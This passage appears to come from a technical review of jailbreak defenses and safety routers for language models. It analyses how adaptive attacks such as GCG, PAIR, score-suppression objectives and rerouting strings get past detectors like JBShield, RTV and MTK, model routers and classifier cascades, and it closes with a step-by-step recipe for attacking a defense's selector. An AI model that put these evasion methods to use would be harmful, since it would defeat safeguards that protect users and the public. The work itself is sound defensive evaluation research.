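The drop of 11 points may not be due to adaptation alone, because the two tests also differed in their prompts and training data. The main test covered nine types of harmful prompt, including plain requests, while the adaptive test covered only two. Both versions of the defense were trained on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. The harmful ones were a mixture of plain requests, hand-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts for the main test, but all plain requests for the adaptive test.

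The appendix includes results for a version trained only on plain requests and tested on the main set of attacks, which allows a fairer comparison. The table uses these results and counts every prompt the system did not reject as a success for the attacker.

| Attack | Undefended | AttentionSwitch, main test prompts | AttentionSwitch, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30.5% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
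| PAIR | 51.1% | 6.2% | 18.5% |

With the training data held constant, both attacks succeeded two to three times as often when they targeted the defense directly. The defense still lowered the average success rate of the two attacks from about 41% to 15%. The improvement varied considerably between models. On DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, the defense lowered the success rate of direct GCG attacks from 42% to 29%. On Llama-3.1, PAIR's success rate fell only from 29% to 22%, a difference that could be due to chance with 235 requests.

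These searches may have been weak as well. On undefended Llama-3.1, GCG succeeded on 9.4% of requests, while asking without an attack worked on 5.5%. Sheng and colleagues got a 42.5% success rate with 200 steps of GCG on the same model. The two teams used different requests and judges, which could explain part of the gap, but a gap this large suggests that Obidov and colleagues ran a much less effective search. They do not report how many steps they used. AttentionSwitch's 98.3% rejection rate under direct GCG on Llama-3.1 is therefore weak evidence that it is robust.

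#### Does adapting to the prompt help?

The main evidence for computing the factors from each prompt is a comparison with a version that learned one fixed factor per head. The prompt-dependent version rejected 96.58% of attacks and the fixed version 82.87%, while both answered almost the same share of harmless prompts. The advantage came mainly from OpenChat, where the rejection rates were 91.6% and 56.3%, and DeepSeek, where they were 92.1% and 73.7%. On Llama-3.1 the rates differed by only 1.5 points.

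All of these figures come from the main test, whose attacks were probably not optimized against the defenses. The appendix names the attack methods and the collections of harmful requests, but not the model on which the attacks were optimized. The undefended models' GCG results are identical to two decimal places in the main and adaptive tests, so Obidov and colleagues most likely made the prompts once on the undefended models and reused them against every defense in the main test. If so, the comparison shows that prompt-dependent factors handle transfer attacks better than fixed factors do.

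A direct attack could shrink this advantage, because the attacker can influence a factor that depends on the prompt but not a fixed one. The adaptive test includes ASGuard, which uses fixed factors and rejected only 65.70% of attacks. But ASGuard also chooses its heads differently and scales each part of a head's output separately, so its result is weak evidence about fixed factors in general. Running the same GCG and PAIR attacks against the fixed version of AttentionSwitch would be a much better test.

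Even that test would not include an attack aimed at the selector. The GCG and PAIR objectives did not reward moving the scaling factors toward their values on harmless prompts, and the GCG objective used to test AlphaSteer had no similar term for the steering vector. Other researchers have directly attacked this kind of internal decision in a different defense, JBShield.

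## A detection gate attacked directly: the case of JBShield

JBShield decides whether to steer a model by checking two scores computed from the model's activations. In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) found that these activations still contain a signal of harm when a harmful request is inside a jailbreak. When they translated the relevant activations into words, plain harmful requests and several kinds of jailbreak both gave words such as "caution" and "warning". Jailbreaks also produced a second signal, often linked to words such as "sure" and "yes", which seemed to override the first. JBShield looks for both signals, which the researchers call the toxic concept and the jailbreak concept.

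### Two scores and a gate

To find the toxic direction $v_t$, Zhang and colleagues pair 30 harmful prompts with 30 harmless ones, subtract the activations within each pair, and take the main direction of the differences. The jailbreak direction $v_j$ comes from comparing 30 jailbreaks of one type with 30 plain harmful prompts. For each direction, they use the layer where the two kinds of prompt differ most. A new prompt $x$ then gets two scores:

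$$s_t(x)=\cos\big(h_t(x)-\bar b,\;v_t\big),\qquad s_j(x)=\cos\big(h_j(x)-\bar m,\;v_j\big).$$

Here $h_t(x)$ and $h_j(x)$ are the activations at the prompt's last token in the two layers, $\bar b$ is the average for harmless prompts, and $\bar m$ is the average for harmful ones. The gate flags the prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds, $s_t\ge T_t$ and $s_j\ge T_j$.

Requiring both scores to be high is meant to avoid false alarms, but it does not always work. A plain harmful request has a high toxic score only, and the model usually refuses it without help. A harmless role-play may have a high jailbreak score only. Zhang and colleagues tested the second case with 850 role-play jailbreaks whose harmful content they had replaced with something harmless. The gate wrongly flagged 7% of these on Llama-3-8B but about 81% on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B.

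A separate mitigation part steers the model by adding the toxic vector, which makes refusal more likely, and subtracting the jailbreak vector. In the original description, JBShield makes these adjustments only when the gate flags the prompt. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes a version that makes each adjustment separately, whenever the corresponding score passes its threshold.

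In the original evaluation, JBShield's mitigation lowered the average attack success rate from 61% to 2% across nine attacks and five models. On Llama-3-8B, eight of the nine attacks had a success rate of 0%. Zhang and colleagues also ran three adaptive attacks whose objectives rewarded weakening the toxic concept and strengthening the jailbreak concept. All three had a success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B, and the highest rate on any model was 18%. However, Derya and Sunar point out that the paper doesn't give the exact objectives and that no code for these attacks is public, which makes it hard to judge how strong the searches were.

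### Aiming at the refusal, the gate or both

Derya and Sunar attacked JBShield on Llama-3-8B with full access to the model and the defense. For each of 100 HarmBench requests, they used GCG's method of swapping tokens in a suffix for at most 600 steps. They replaced GCG's usual objective with three based on the model's activations.

The first attack targets only the model's refusal, by moving the activation at one layer away from the direction associated with refusing. That direction comes from comparing average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The second, a selection attack, lowers the toxic score, the jailbreak score or a weighted mixture of the two. The third, a joint attack, weakens the refusal and lowers the toxic score together.

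An attack counted as successful if the gate did not flag the prompt and an automated judge rated the answer harmful. Derya and Sunar calculated the success rate using only the requests for which the search produced a candidate prompt. The last column of the table counts successes among all 100 requests.

| Target | Prompts produced | Toxic score fired | Jailbreak score fired | Reported success rate | Successes per 100 requests |
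|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 98 | 92.8% | 100% | 6.1% | 6 |
| Jailbreak score only | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Both scores, full weight on each | 98 | 72.4% | 27.5% | 14.2% | 14 |
| Toxic score only | 94 | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 47 |
| Refusal and toxic score | 88 | 0% | 100% | 53.4% | 47 |

Attacking only the refusal barely worked, because the gate still caught nearly every prompt. Changing the layers or the collection of requests did not help, with success rates between 1% and 3% in the other four settings. An evaluator who ran only this attack would have concluded that JBShield was robust.

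#### The same number of successes

The joint attack and the attack on the toxic score each succeeded 47 times. The joint attack has the higher success rate (53.4% of 88 prompts, against 50.0% of 94) only because the rates leave out requests for which the search found no prompt. There were 12 of these for the joint attack and six for the attack on the toxic score, and they should count as failures for the attacker. These results don't support Derya and Sunar's conclusion that the joint attack is the strongest and that a successful attack needs both aims.

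The joint attack also had a better stopping rule. It continued until the prompt passed the gate and the model stopped refusing, whereas the attacks on the scores stopped as soon as the gate no longer flagged the prompt, even if the model would refuse it. With the same rule as the joint attack, the attack on the toxic score might have succeeded more often.

The two attacks may still differ in strength, because tests on 100 requests can easily miss a gap of ten percentage points. Derya and Sunar also repeated the joint attack after recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 prompts of each kind. The attack succeeded on 38 to 59 of 100 requests, so the choice of calibration prompts mattered far more than any difference between the two objectives in the main test. These results are good evidence that the weakness does not depend on one unlucky threshold, but the comparison between the two attacks does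 not show that adding the refusal term helps.

#### Why suppressing one score was enough

A gate that needs two signals lets through every prompt that lacks either one:

$$\{x: s_t(x)<T_t\}\;\cup\;\{x: s_j(x)<T_j\}.$$

The attacker can suppress whichever score is more useful and, as with any selector, needs only one set of prompts that the gate handles badly. All 88 prompts from the joint attack still had jailbreak scores above the threshold, so the gate detected the jailbreak style every time but did not act on it because the toxic score was low.

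The results for the other selection attacks depended on which score the search suppressed. When the search targeted only the jailbreak score, it got that score below its threshold within a few steps, but the model then refused every request. The gate's designers had expected this case, in which a plain harmful request needs no extra protection. When the search targeted both scores with full weight, it usually ended by suppressing the jailbreak score. Only 27 of the 98 prompts got below the toxic threshold, and 14 prompts succeeded, or about one for every two with a low toxic score. This was the same rate as when the search targeted only the toxic score. Adding the jailbreak score mostly led the search to prompts that passed the gate but that the model refused.

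Lowering the toxic score probably also weakened the refusal, because the toxic and refusal directions both come from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. If so, the attacker's two goals were largely compatible. However, prompts optimized only against the refusal direction usually kept a high toxic score.

A gate that raised an alarm on either score would have caught all 47 successful prompts. It would also flag more harmless role-play, and an attacker would respond by trying to suppress both scores. That might be difficult, because Derya and Sunar observed that the jailbreak score rose sharply as the toxic score fell. However, their searches stopped once either score was low enough, so they do not show whether an attacker could suppress both.

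#### The mitigation part

With JBShield's mitigation active, the joint attack succeeded on up to 30.7% of the prompts it produced, or 27 successes per 100 requests, compared with 47 against the gate alone. The prompts had low toxic scores and high jailbreak scores, so the defense still subtracted the jailbreak vector but no longer added the toxic one. That subtraction stopped some attacks that had passed the gate.

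This protection exists only if the two adjustments work independently. Under the original description, a prompt that passes the gate gets no steering, so the relevant figure would be 47. Even for the independent version, 27 may understate the weakness, because Derya and Sunar's objective contained no term for the mitigation. An attack optimized against the steered model might do better.

### A detector that reads several layers

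Derya and Sunar also proposed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the model's activations align with the refusal direction in layers 18, 25 and 32, at each of the prompt's last five tokens. These 15 numbers form what they call a fingerprint. RTV compares the fingerprint with those of 100 harmless and 100 plain harmful prompts, using

$$M(x)=\min\big(d_+(x),\,d_-(x)\big).$$

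Here $d_+$ and $d_-$ are the Mahalanobis distances to the harmless and harmful groups. Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together. RTV flags a prompt if it is far from both groups. It lets plain harmful requests through, assuming the model will refuse them.

RTV needs no jailbreaks for calibration, whereas JBShield needs examples of each attack type. RTV also detected the earlier joint attack with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. RTV caught all 164 attack prompts at a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, and 81% of them at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Even flagging 1% of ordinary prompts would cause many false alarms in a large product.

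These attacks were optimized against JBShield, so for RTV they were transfer attacks. Derya and Sunar therefore designed two new attacks with full knowledge of RTV. One weakened the refusal at layer 18 and the other at layers 18 and 32, and both included a term meant to make the fingerprint look harmless. They succeeded on 4% and 7% of requests. The more successful attack averaged 514.5 steps per request, about 13 times as many as the joint attack on JBShield.

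Most of the reported search effort comes from searches that failed, so the figure overstates how much effort a successful attack takes. Successful searches averaged 181 steps for the better attack, less than five times the earlier attack's average, and only 70.5 steps for the other attack.

#### Was the search trying to evade RTV?

Derya and Sunar's measurements do not support their explanation for the low success rate. They attribute it to a conflict between the attacker's goals, because a prompt must move away from the refusal direction to get an answer but toward it at layer 18 to look harmless. At that layer, harmless prompts had positive alignment values, harmful prompts had negative ones, and the joint attack's prompts were near zero. Weakening the refusal had therefore moved the attack's prompts part of the way toward the harmless group.

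A conflict between layers is more plausible, because by layer 32 the same prompts had moved back toward the harmful group. An attacker may be able to make a prompt look harmless at one layer without controlling how later layers process it.

The objective used to attack RTV raises a more serious doubt. For the single-layer attack, the paper gives the quantity to minimize as

$$-\cos(r_{18},h_{18})+\frac{\lambda}{d_+(x)^2+\epsilon},$$

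where $r_{18}$ is the refusal direction at layer 18, $h_{18}$ is the activation there, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The second term is supposed to bring the fingerprint closer to the harmless group. But it gets smaller as $d_+$ grows, so minimizing it would push the fingerprint farther away. The attack on two layers has the same term.

This may be a misprint. The published formula for the attack on JBShield's scores also has the wrong sign, yet that attack clearly lowered the scores. But even with the sign reversed, the evasion term here would be very weak. It would change by only 0.0025 between a distance of 7.1, the median for the earlier attack prompts, and RTV's threshold of about 4.7. The cosine in the first term can vary between −1 and 1, so the evasion term would have had little influence on the search. Derya and Sunar tried five values of $\lambda$ on 20 requests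 and chose the smallest because it had the highest success rate. That could reflect a real conflict between the two terms, but it could also mean that the evasion term had the wrong sign.

The attack also used only one of the two ways to evade RTV. An attacker could instead try to get an answer while keeping the fingerprint close to the plain harmful group. This may be harder, since the model normally refuses those prompts, but JBShield failed because an attacker could choose between two ways to evade it.

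An attack that isn't adapted to the defense might exceed the 7% success rate. RTV detected 58% of stored PAIR prompts and 72% of AutoDAN prompts, compared with 77% and 97% for JBShield. In the original JBShield tests, PAIR succeeded on 30% of requests against undefended Llama-3-8B. If RTV missed 42% of those successful prompts, PAIR would succeed on about 13% of requests. This estimate is rough because the tests used different requests and successful PAIR prompts may be easier or harder to detect than others.

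Derya and Sunar tested their own defense, RTV, on one model, and both of their adaptive attacks were variants of GCG. The two short searches rarely beat RTV, although each either beat JBShield's gate or closely resembles a search that did. These results are weak evidence that the attacker's goals conflict, and even weaker evidence that a better search would fail.

### Other measurements of the conflict

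Two other teams have tested detectors that read many layers. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first attacked four older detectors that rely on a model's internal values. Their joint attacks combined GCG's usual objective with a term for evading each detector. They estimated that these attacks got a harmful answer without detection on average 60% of the time on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna. For these detectors, getting a harmful answer and evading detection do not seem to conflict much.

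Their own detector, MTK, ranks stored harmless and harmful prompts at every layer by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt. It flags the new prompt if the pattern of rankings across layers is unusual. The estimated success rate against MTK was 17% on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna. Hangtao Zhang and colleagues obtained all these estimates by multiplying the share of prompts that got harmful answers by the share that escaped detection. This assumes the two outcomes are independent, so the estimates can't be used to tell whether prompts that escape detection are less likely to get harmful answers.

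The results at different settings are more informative. One objective against MTK pulled the activations toward those of all the stored harmless prompts. When the weight on evasion rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the detection rate fell from 80% to 29%, but the share of harmful answers also fell, from 62% to 21%. This pattern would appear if evading detection really conflicted with getting harmful answers. With another objective, more weight on evasion raised the detection rate from 75% to 100%, which suggests the search was failing. MTK's rankings have no usable gradient, so all the attacks relied on approximations, and a better approximation might weaken the apparent conflict.

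Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, report a similar pattern for SALO, a detector that looks for signs of refusal across several middle layers and all the tokens of a prompt. They ran GCG on 70 requests against Qwen2.5-7B, with and without a loss term for evading SALO. Adding the term lowered the detection rate from 98.6% to 84.3%, but it also reduced the number of harmful answers from 18 to five. In some cases the suffix seemed to distract the model from the request. For example, the model answered a request about manipulating financial markets with a confused reply about "pylint", a programming tool named in the suffix.

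The counts in the evasive run are too small to support Hu and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker cannot hide the refusal signal without destroying the harmful request. Of the 70 prompts, 11 escaped detection, five got harmful answers and one did both. If the two outcomes were unrelated, we would expect 0.8 prompts to do both. The fall in harmful answers is better evidence of a conflict between the two goals, but the search ran for only 50 steps and gave evasion five times the weight of getting an answer. A longer search with more even weights might have found more prompts that did both.

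## Choosing which model or filter handles the prompt

JBShield, RTV and MTK each guard a single model. A router instead decides which of several models will answer. Like the routers described earlier, it usually compares a score with a threshold. The score might be the estimated probability that an expensive model would answer better than a cheap one. The operator uses a sample of ordinary prompts to set the threshold so that the desired share goes to the expensive model. With more than two models, a router can score each one and pick the highest. Mixture-of-experts language models similarly choose which parts of the network, called experts, to run, which saves computation. Work including *MISROUTER* (Fei, He and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's safety behavior can depend on which experts run.

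### Control-plane integrity

Shafran and colleagues use the term "control plane" for the part of a system that decides which models run and what text each receives. The operator has a policy about those decisions. For a router meant to save money, the policy might be that at most a share $\epsilon$ of $n$ queries goes to the strong, expensive model:

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[i_j=\text{strong}]\le\epsilon,$$

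where $i_j$ is the model that handles query $j$. The control plane has integrity if users can't make it violate the policy by the way they write their queries.

An attack on the control plane changes the choice $g(x)$ in $S(x)=f_{g(x)}(x)$, whereas an ordinary adversarial example changes the output $S(x)$. The attacker may want the strong model's normal answer, as when a customer pays the cheap rate but gets the expensive model. An evaluator who checks only the answers could therefore miss the attack.

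Shafran and colleagues note that rerouting could also help an attacker get past a safety system that assigns different kinds of harmful content to different models. Their experiments are about cost, and they left this possibility to later work.

### The rerouting experiments

The tests covered four open-source routers. One compares the query with past queries, one computes a score for each model, one is a small text classifier, and one is a fine-tuned Llama model that rates the query's difficulty. Each router's threshold was set so that about half of the queries would go to the strong model.

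The attack put a string of ten tokens in front of the query. A random search found the string by keeping changes that raised the router's score. The search didn't use any particular query, so the attacker could reuse one string for every query. Simply telling the router that the query was complex worked in only a few cases.

When the attacker had access to the router's scores, the strings moved an average of 94% of queries from the cheap model to the strong one, with rates from 73% to 100% depending on the router and the type of question. When strings found using one router were used against another, the average fell to 70%. On multiple-choice questions, the rates for different combinations of routers ranged from 16% to 82%.

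Strings from the open-source routers also transferred to commercial ones, but the results varied widely. They moved 79% to 91% of the cheap model's queries on Unify but only 15% to 21% on NotDiamond, where most queries already went to the strong model. On OpenRouter, nine of the 40 strings redirected every query and the rest had no effect. These tests date from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how robust the same services are now.

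The strings did not noticeably damage the answers. The best evidence comes from the multiple-choice questions, where the strong and cheap models were about equally accurate (66% and 64%), so sending more questions to the strong model could not have hidden much damage. Accuracy on these questions was 61–67% without the strings and 64–66% with them. On school mathematics, where the strong model was much better, the attack raised accuracy from 44–50% to 63–67%.

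#### Why filtering odd text failed

The strings looked like gibberish, which suggests they are easy to detect by their high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns them low probability. For one router, a perplexity threshold caught 97% of the altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones.

Shafran and colleagues then changed the search to maximize

$$S_\theta(c\,\Vert\,x)-\alpha\,\lvert\text{PPL}(c)-\rho\rvert,$$

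where $c\,\Vert\,x$ is the string followed by the query, PPL is perplexity, $\rho$ is the average perplexity of ordinary queries and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The same threshold then caught none of the altered queries in their example. The new strings were somewhat less effective on some routers. On multiple-choice questions, one router's rerouting rate fell from 100% to 66% and another's only from 95% to 89%. Looking natural and changing the route therefore conflict a little, but not enough to make the filter a good defense.

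### From cost to safety

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, examined the safety of routing between GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, as the cheap one. They tested 50 harmful requests, each asked directly and through four types of jailbreak, for a total of 250 prompts. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of these prompts and Mixtral to 76.0%. The attacker here wants the prompt sent to the cheap model because it is less protected.

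The router makes the system much less safe even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that half of the harmful prompts went to each model, and the system gave harmful answers to 40% to 45% of them. In practice, an operator would set the threshold using ordinary traffic. For two of the four routers, the harmful prompts had a lower median score than ordinary open-ended questions, so a threshold set using those questions would have sent more than half of the harmful prompts to Mixtral.

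The next table shows the results when the attacker used the router's scores to search for a string. The last column gives the expected rate if the string only changes the route, computed from the two models' separate failure rates.

| Router | Harmful answers, no string | Sent to Mixtral with string | Harmful answers with string | Expected from routing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 45.2% | 61.4% | 52.4% | 50.7% |
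| Score for each model | 42.8% | 96.2% | 73.4% | 73.5% |
| Similar past queries | 45.2% | 72.6% | 58.9% | 58.0% |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 40.4% | 47.8% | 39.5% | 41.8% |

The attack nearly removed GPT-4o's protection on one router but didn't help the attacker on another. Shafran and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they tried to send harmless queries to the cheap model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an odd string makes a query look more complex, which pushes it toward the strong model. If so, it is harder to use this kind of attack to reach the cheap model.

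The last two columns agree fairly closely, which suggests that the strings did little to weaken the jailbreaks. The strings may still have weakened them slightly, because the expected rates assume that each model received a typical mix of the prompts. Even without a string, the measured rates differed from the expected 43% by up to three points.

#### A detector in front of the router

Zhang and colleagues propose a detector called RerouteGuard that blocks suspicious queries before they reach the router. They trained it on pairs of queries to tell whether the two were of the same kind (both ordinary or both with rerouting strings) or of different kinds. It pairs each new query with four ordinary ones and blocks the new query if most of the pairs seem to differ in kind. It caught almost every rerouting attempt in the main tests. When all four routers voted on the destination instead, the strings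 still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

These tests cover only part of the safety problem. The strings were new to the detector but came from the same attack methods as its training strings. The researchers attached them to ordinary questions and did not test the detector on the harmful prompts. The paper puts the average false alarm rate below 2.5% in its introduction but below 4% in its conclusion. Either limit would allow far more false alarms than Anthropic's earlier filters caused, and those filters were already hard to deploy.

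The detector is also a selector, so an attacker can target it. When Zhang and colleagues tested this, an attacker who saw only the router's and detector's scores never succeeded, but one who could compute gradients succeeded 26% to 32% of the time. The score-only attack's failure is weak evidence of robustness because its search scored the attacker's string alone, whereas the detector would later see the string attached to a query.

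The second search may also have been weaker than it should have been. Its loss includes the term

$$-\log\big(D(t\oplus q)+\epsilon\big),$$

where $D$ is the detector's estimated probability that string $t$ and query $q$ form an attack, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Minimizing this term raises $D$, so it rewards the search for getting caught. This could be a misprint, like the similar sign in the RTV paper. If the experiment used the formula as printed, a corrected attack would probably succeed more often.

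### Choosing between two guards

Some safety systems choose between filters to save computation. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts with two guard models, which are language models trained to label a prompt or an exchange as harmful or safe. One has one billion parameters and the other has eight billion. In one example, the small guard wrongly flagged an exchange about hiding a body in the video game *Hitman*, while the large one correctly labeled it safe.

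Lee and colleagues train a router to find cases where the large guard is right and the small one is wrong. The training label is 1 for these cases and 0 otherwise. The router computes a score from the small guard's final internal state and calls the large guard if the score exceeds a threshold.

Lee and colleagues measured the guards with the F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms and equals 1 for a guard that makes no mistakes. On one test set, the small guard scored 0.67 and the large one 0.71. Perfect routing would have scored 0.81 while using the large guard on only 5% of cases, because each guard is right on some cases that the other gets wrong. The real router was far from perfect, with an average F1 score of 0.50 over six test sets for finding the cases that needed the large guard. It still did better than the alternatives, which relied on the small guard's uncertainty.

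An attacker wants a harmful prompt that the small guard labels safe and the router classifies as easy. The router then doesn't send the prompt to the large guard, and only the chat model's own training can prevent a harmful response. Calling the large guard unnecessarily for an easy prompt mostly wastes computation.

Fooling the small guard and the router together may not be much harder than fooling the guard alone, because both use the same internal state. If the router had its own text encoder, an attacker would at least have to fool two different networks. Lee and colleagues tried such a router to improve accuracy, but it overfitted badly.

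They also prove a limit on the system's average loss, or risk:

$$R_{\text{adaptive}}\le R_{\text{oracle}}+M\sqrt{P(I\ne t)}.$$

Here $R_{\text{oracle}}$ is the risk with perfect routing, $M$ measures how much the guards' losses differ, and $P(I\ne t)$ is the probability that the router chooses the wrong guard, averaged over a fixed distribution of prompts. An attacker submits only prompts that the router gets wrong, so the probability for those prompts can be close to 1, and the limit then offers little protection.

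Lee and colleagues examined the router's choices on stored jailbreaks but did not attack the router itself. The router called the large guard most often for attacks based on persuasion and less often for GCG. The researchers suggest that the small guard's training data already included GCG attacks. That makes the small guard a reasonable choice for familiar GCG suffixes, but perhaps not for a new suffix optimized against both the guard and the router.

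### A cheap check before an expensive one

The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* has the same structure. A probe reads the protected model's internal values while it writes its answer. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier also examines the exchange. In a trial on real traffic, about 5.5% of exchanges reached this second stage. The final score for those exchanges is

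$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

An attacker wants a harmful exchange to get a low probe score, so that the answer gets through without the second check. A low probe score also helps the attacker if the exchange does reach the second stage, because the probe supplies more than half of the weight in the final score. But the probe keeps checking as the answer appears, so the attacker has to keep the score low throughout the harmful answer, not just make the prompt look harmless.

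Cunningham and colleagues found that errors were more independent between the probe and the classifier than between two separate classifiers, which is a good reason to combine the probe with the classifier.

Paid testers attacked four versions of the system, looking for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To count as a "high-risk vulnerability", a strategy had to work on more than five questions and produce answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

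| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 |

This is much stronger evidence than a test on stored prompts, since the testers could adapt to the whole system, including its first stage. It also suggests that adding a first check that takes little compute did not make the system much less safe. But comparing the second and third rows does not isolate the effect of that check, because the third system used a newer model for its better classifier, and the researchers had changed the questions and rewards.

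The vulnerability counts are also too small to rank the systems precisely. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Testers differ in skill as well. No paid tester found a strategy that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the third system, but experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

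Cunningham and colleagues describe a related design at OpenAI, where a fast classifier checks whether the content is about a sensitive topic such as biology and, if it is, triggers a second check that uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak instead. To get past OpenAI's classifier, an attacker would have to hide the topic, which may be harder to do without also confusing the model. But a topic check also sends many more harmless biology questions to the second stage.

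### Rerouting in deployed products

Claude Fable 5, like Claude Opus 5, passes flagged requests to another model. When Anthropic released it in June 2026, the system sent certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a later arrangement that sends biology and chemistry requests to Opus 5 and requests about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and the replacement model has its own safeguards. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API have to turn on switching themselves; otherwise, a flagged request stops.

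According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI's coding tool Codex had a similar arrangement. Its classifiers sent suspicious cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cybersecurity skills, and the tool notified the user of the switch.

In these products, sending a request to the weaker model is safer because that model can do less harm. The opposite was true in the RerouteGuard experiments, where the cheap model was the dangerous one. Here, an attacker wants the classifier to miss the request so that the most capable model answers it. A false alarm gives an honest user a somewhat worse answer, but an attacker who triggers one reaches only the weaker model.

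#### What the notice reveals

An attacker who sees a switch learns what the selector decided, which a plain refusal may not reveal. Fable 5 originally hid one safeguard that limited help with building advanced AI models. After researchers complained, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make this switch visible too. Anthropic's developer account explained the original decision in a statement that frb1 copied in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust."

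The notice gives attackers only a yes-or-no answer, which is less useful for a search than a score. Anthropic also makes some of this probing more expensive by charging for certain requests, including biology requests, that the classifiers block before any output. It says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

Hiding the switch would leave honest users with weaker answers and no explanation. The choice of model or filter could also depend partly on information outside the prompt, such as who sent it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a pilot that grants access to stronger cybersecurity capabilities based on identity and trust. Rewriting a prompt doesn't change who sent it, although an attacker could still steal or misuse a trusted account.

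#### What the developers disclose about testing

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes internal and external attempts to break the cybersecurity safeguards. It also reports that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because the classifiers kept switching to Opus 4.8. This shows that the selector recognizes ordinary cybersecurity work. The tasks probably didn't disguise their purpose, so the result is little evidence of how the selector handles attackers who disguise theirs.

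The tests with real attackers are more informative. SecurityWeek reported that more than 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing turned up no universal jailbreak, and Anthropic's system card for the later Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. But a universal jailbreak has to work on many requests, and an attacker may need an answer to only one. Another reason for caution is that experts succeeded against the earlier two-stage system after paid testers had failed. SecurityBrief Asia reported that Anthropic also said no system was likely to stop every attempt indefinitely.

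The selector also changes after release. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier to let more harmless questions through, which cut biology-related switches by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the old classifier had a wide safety margin, so it also blocked many requests that were almost certainly harmless. The company checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use ones, which could serve good or harmful ends. The announcement says that the classifiers must resist jailbreaks but gives no success rate for attacks before or after the change. A narrower margin could make evasion easier, because a harmful request may need less disguise to get through, but better training could make it harder. Attack results for the old classifier can't show which effect is larger.

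## Building a test attack that includes the selector

When a developer changes a selector, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier, earlier attack results no longer describe the system. Developers therefore need a test that they can repeat on their own defense. It can follow four steps:

1. List every decision the system makes about a prompt.
2. Attack each component separately, with the selector overridden.
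3. Measure how far an attacker can move the selector while the request keeps its meaning.
4. Search for prompts that reach a weak component and also get a harmful answer from it.

Step 4 is the actual attack. If an evaluator skips the earlier steps and the search fails, they can't tell whether the defense is strong or the search was weak.

### Listing the decisions

For each decision the defense makes, the evaluator records what the system reads, which options it has, whether the choice is hard, weighted or random, and what an attacker could observe. There are often more decisions than the description of the defense suggests. SemanticSmooth, for example, makes six, including the policy's choice, two random draws and a vote.

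Decisions inside the protected model are easy to miss. *Depth, Not Breadth* tested SAGE, a defense that instructs the model to judge each prompt before answering it. The judgment and the answer come from the same run of the model, so the judgment is as random as the rest of the text. An evaluator who listed SAGE as a fixed instruction would miss that randomness. The list should also cover what the system does when a classifier fails to respond and what it stores from earlier turns.

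### Attacking each component on its own

Next comes forced selection. The evaluator makes component $k$ handle every prompt and runs the strongest available attack against it. Let $R_k$ be the set of test requests on which this attack succeeds. If an attacker could send any prompt to any component at no cost, they would succeed on the share

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\bigcup_k R_k\Big|$$

of the $n$ requests.

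This figure also provides a check on the later search. A prompt that beats the whole system has beaten the component that handled it, so the same prompt would succeed with that component forced. If the joint attack succeeds on a request outside the union, the forced attacks missed something and need a longer run. (When components behave randomly, a few such cases may be due to chance.)

When a defense varies its strength, the evaluator can fix the strength at several values, including the average that ordinary harmless prompts receive. With AdaSteer, some of these values would push the model toward compliance. The evaluator should devote most of the computing budget to the component that normally handles harmless prompts, because an attacker will usually try to reach it.

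### Moving the selector without losing the request

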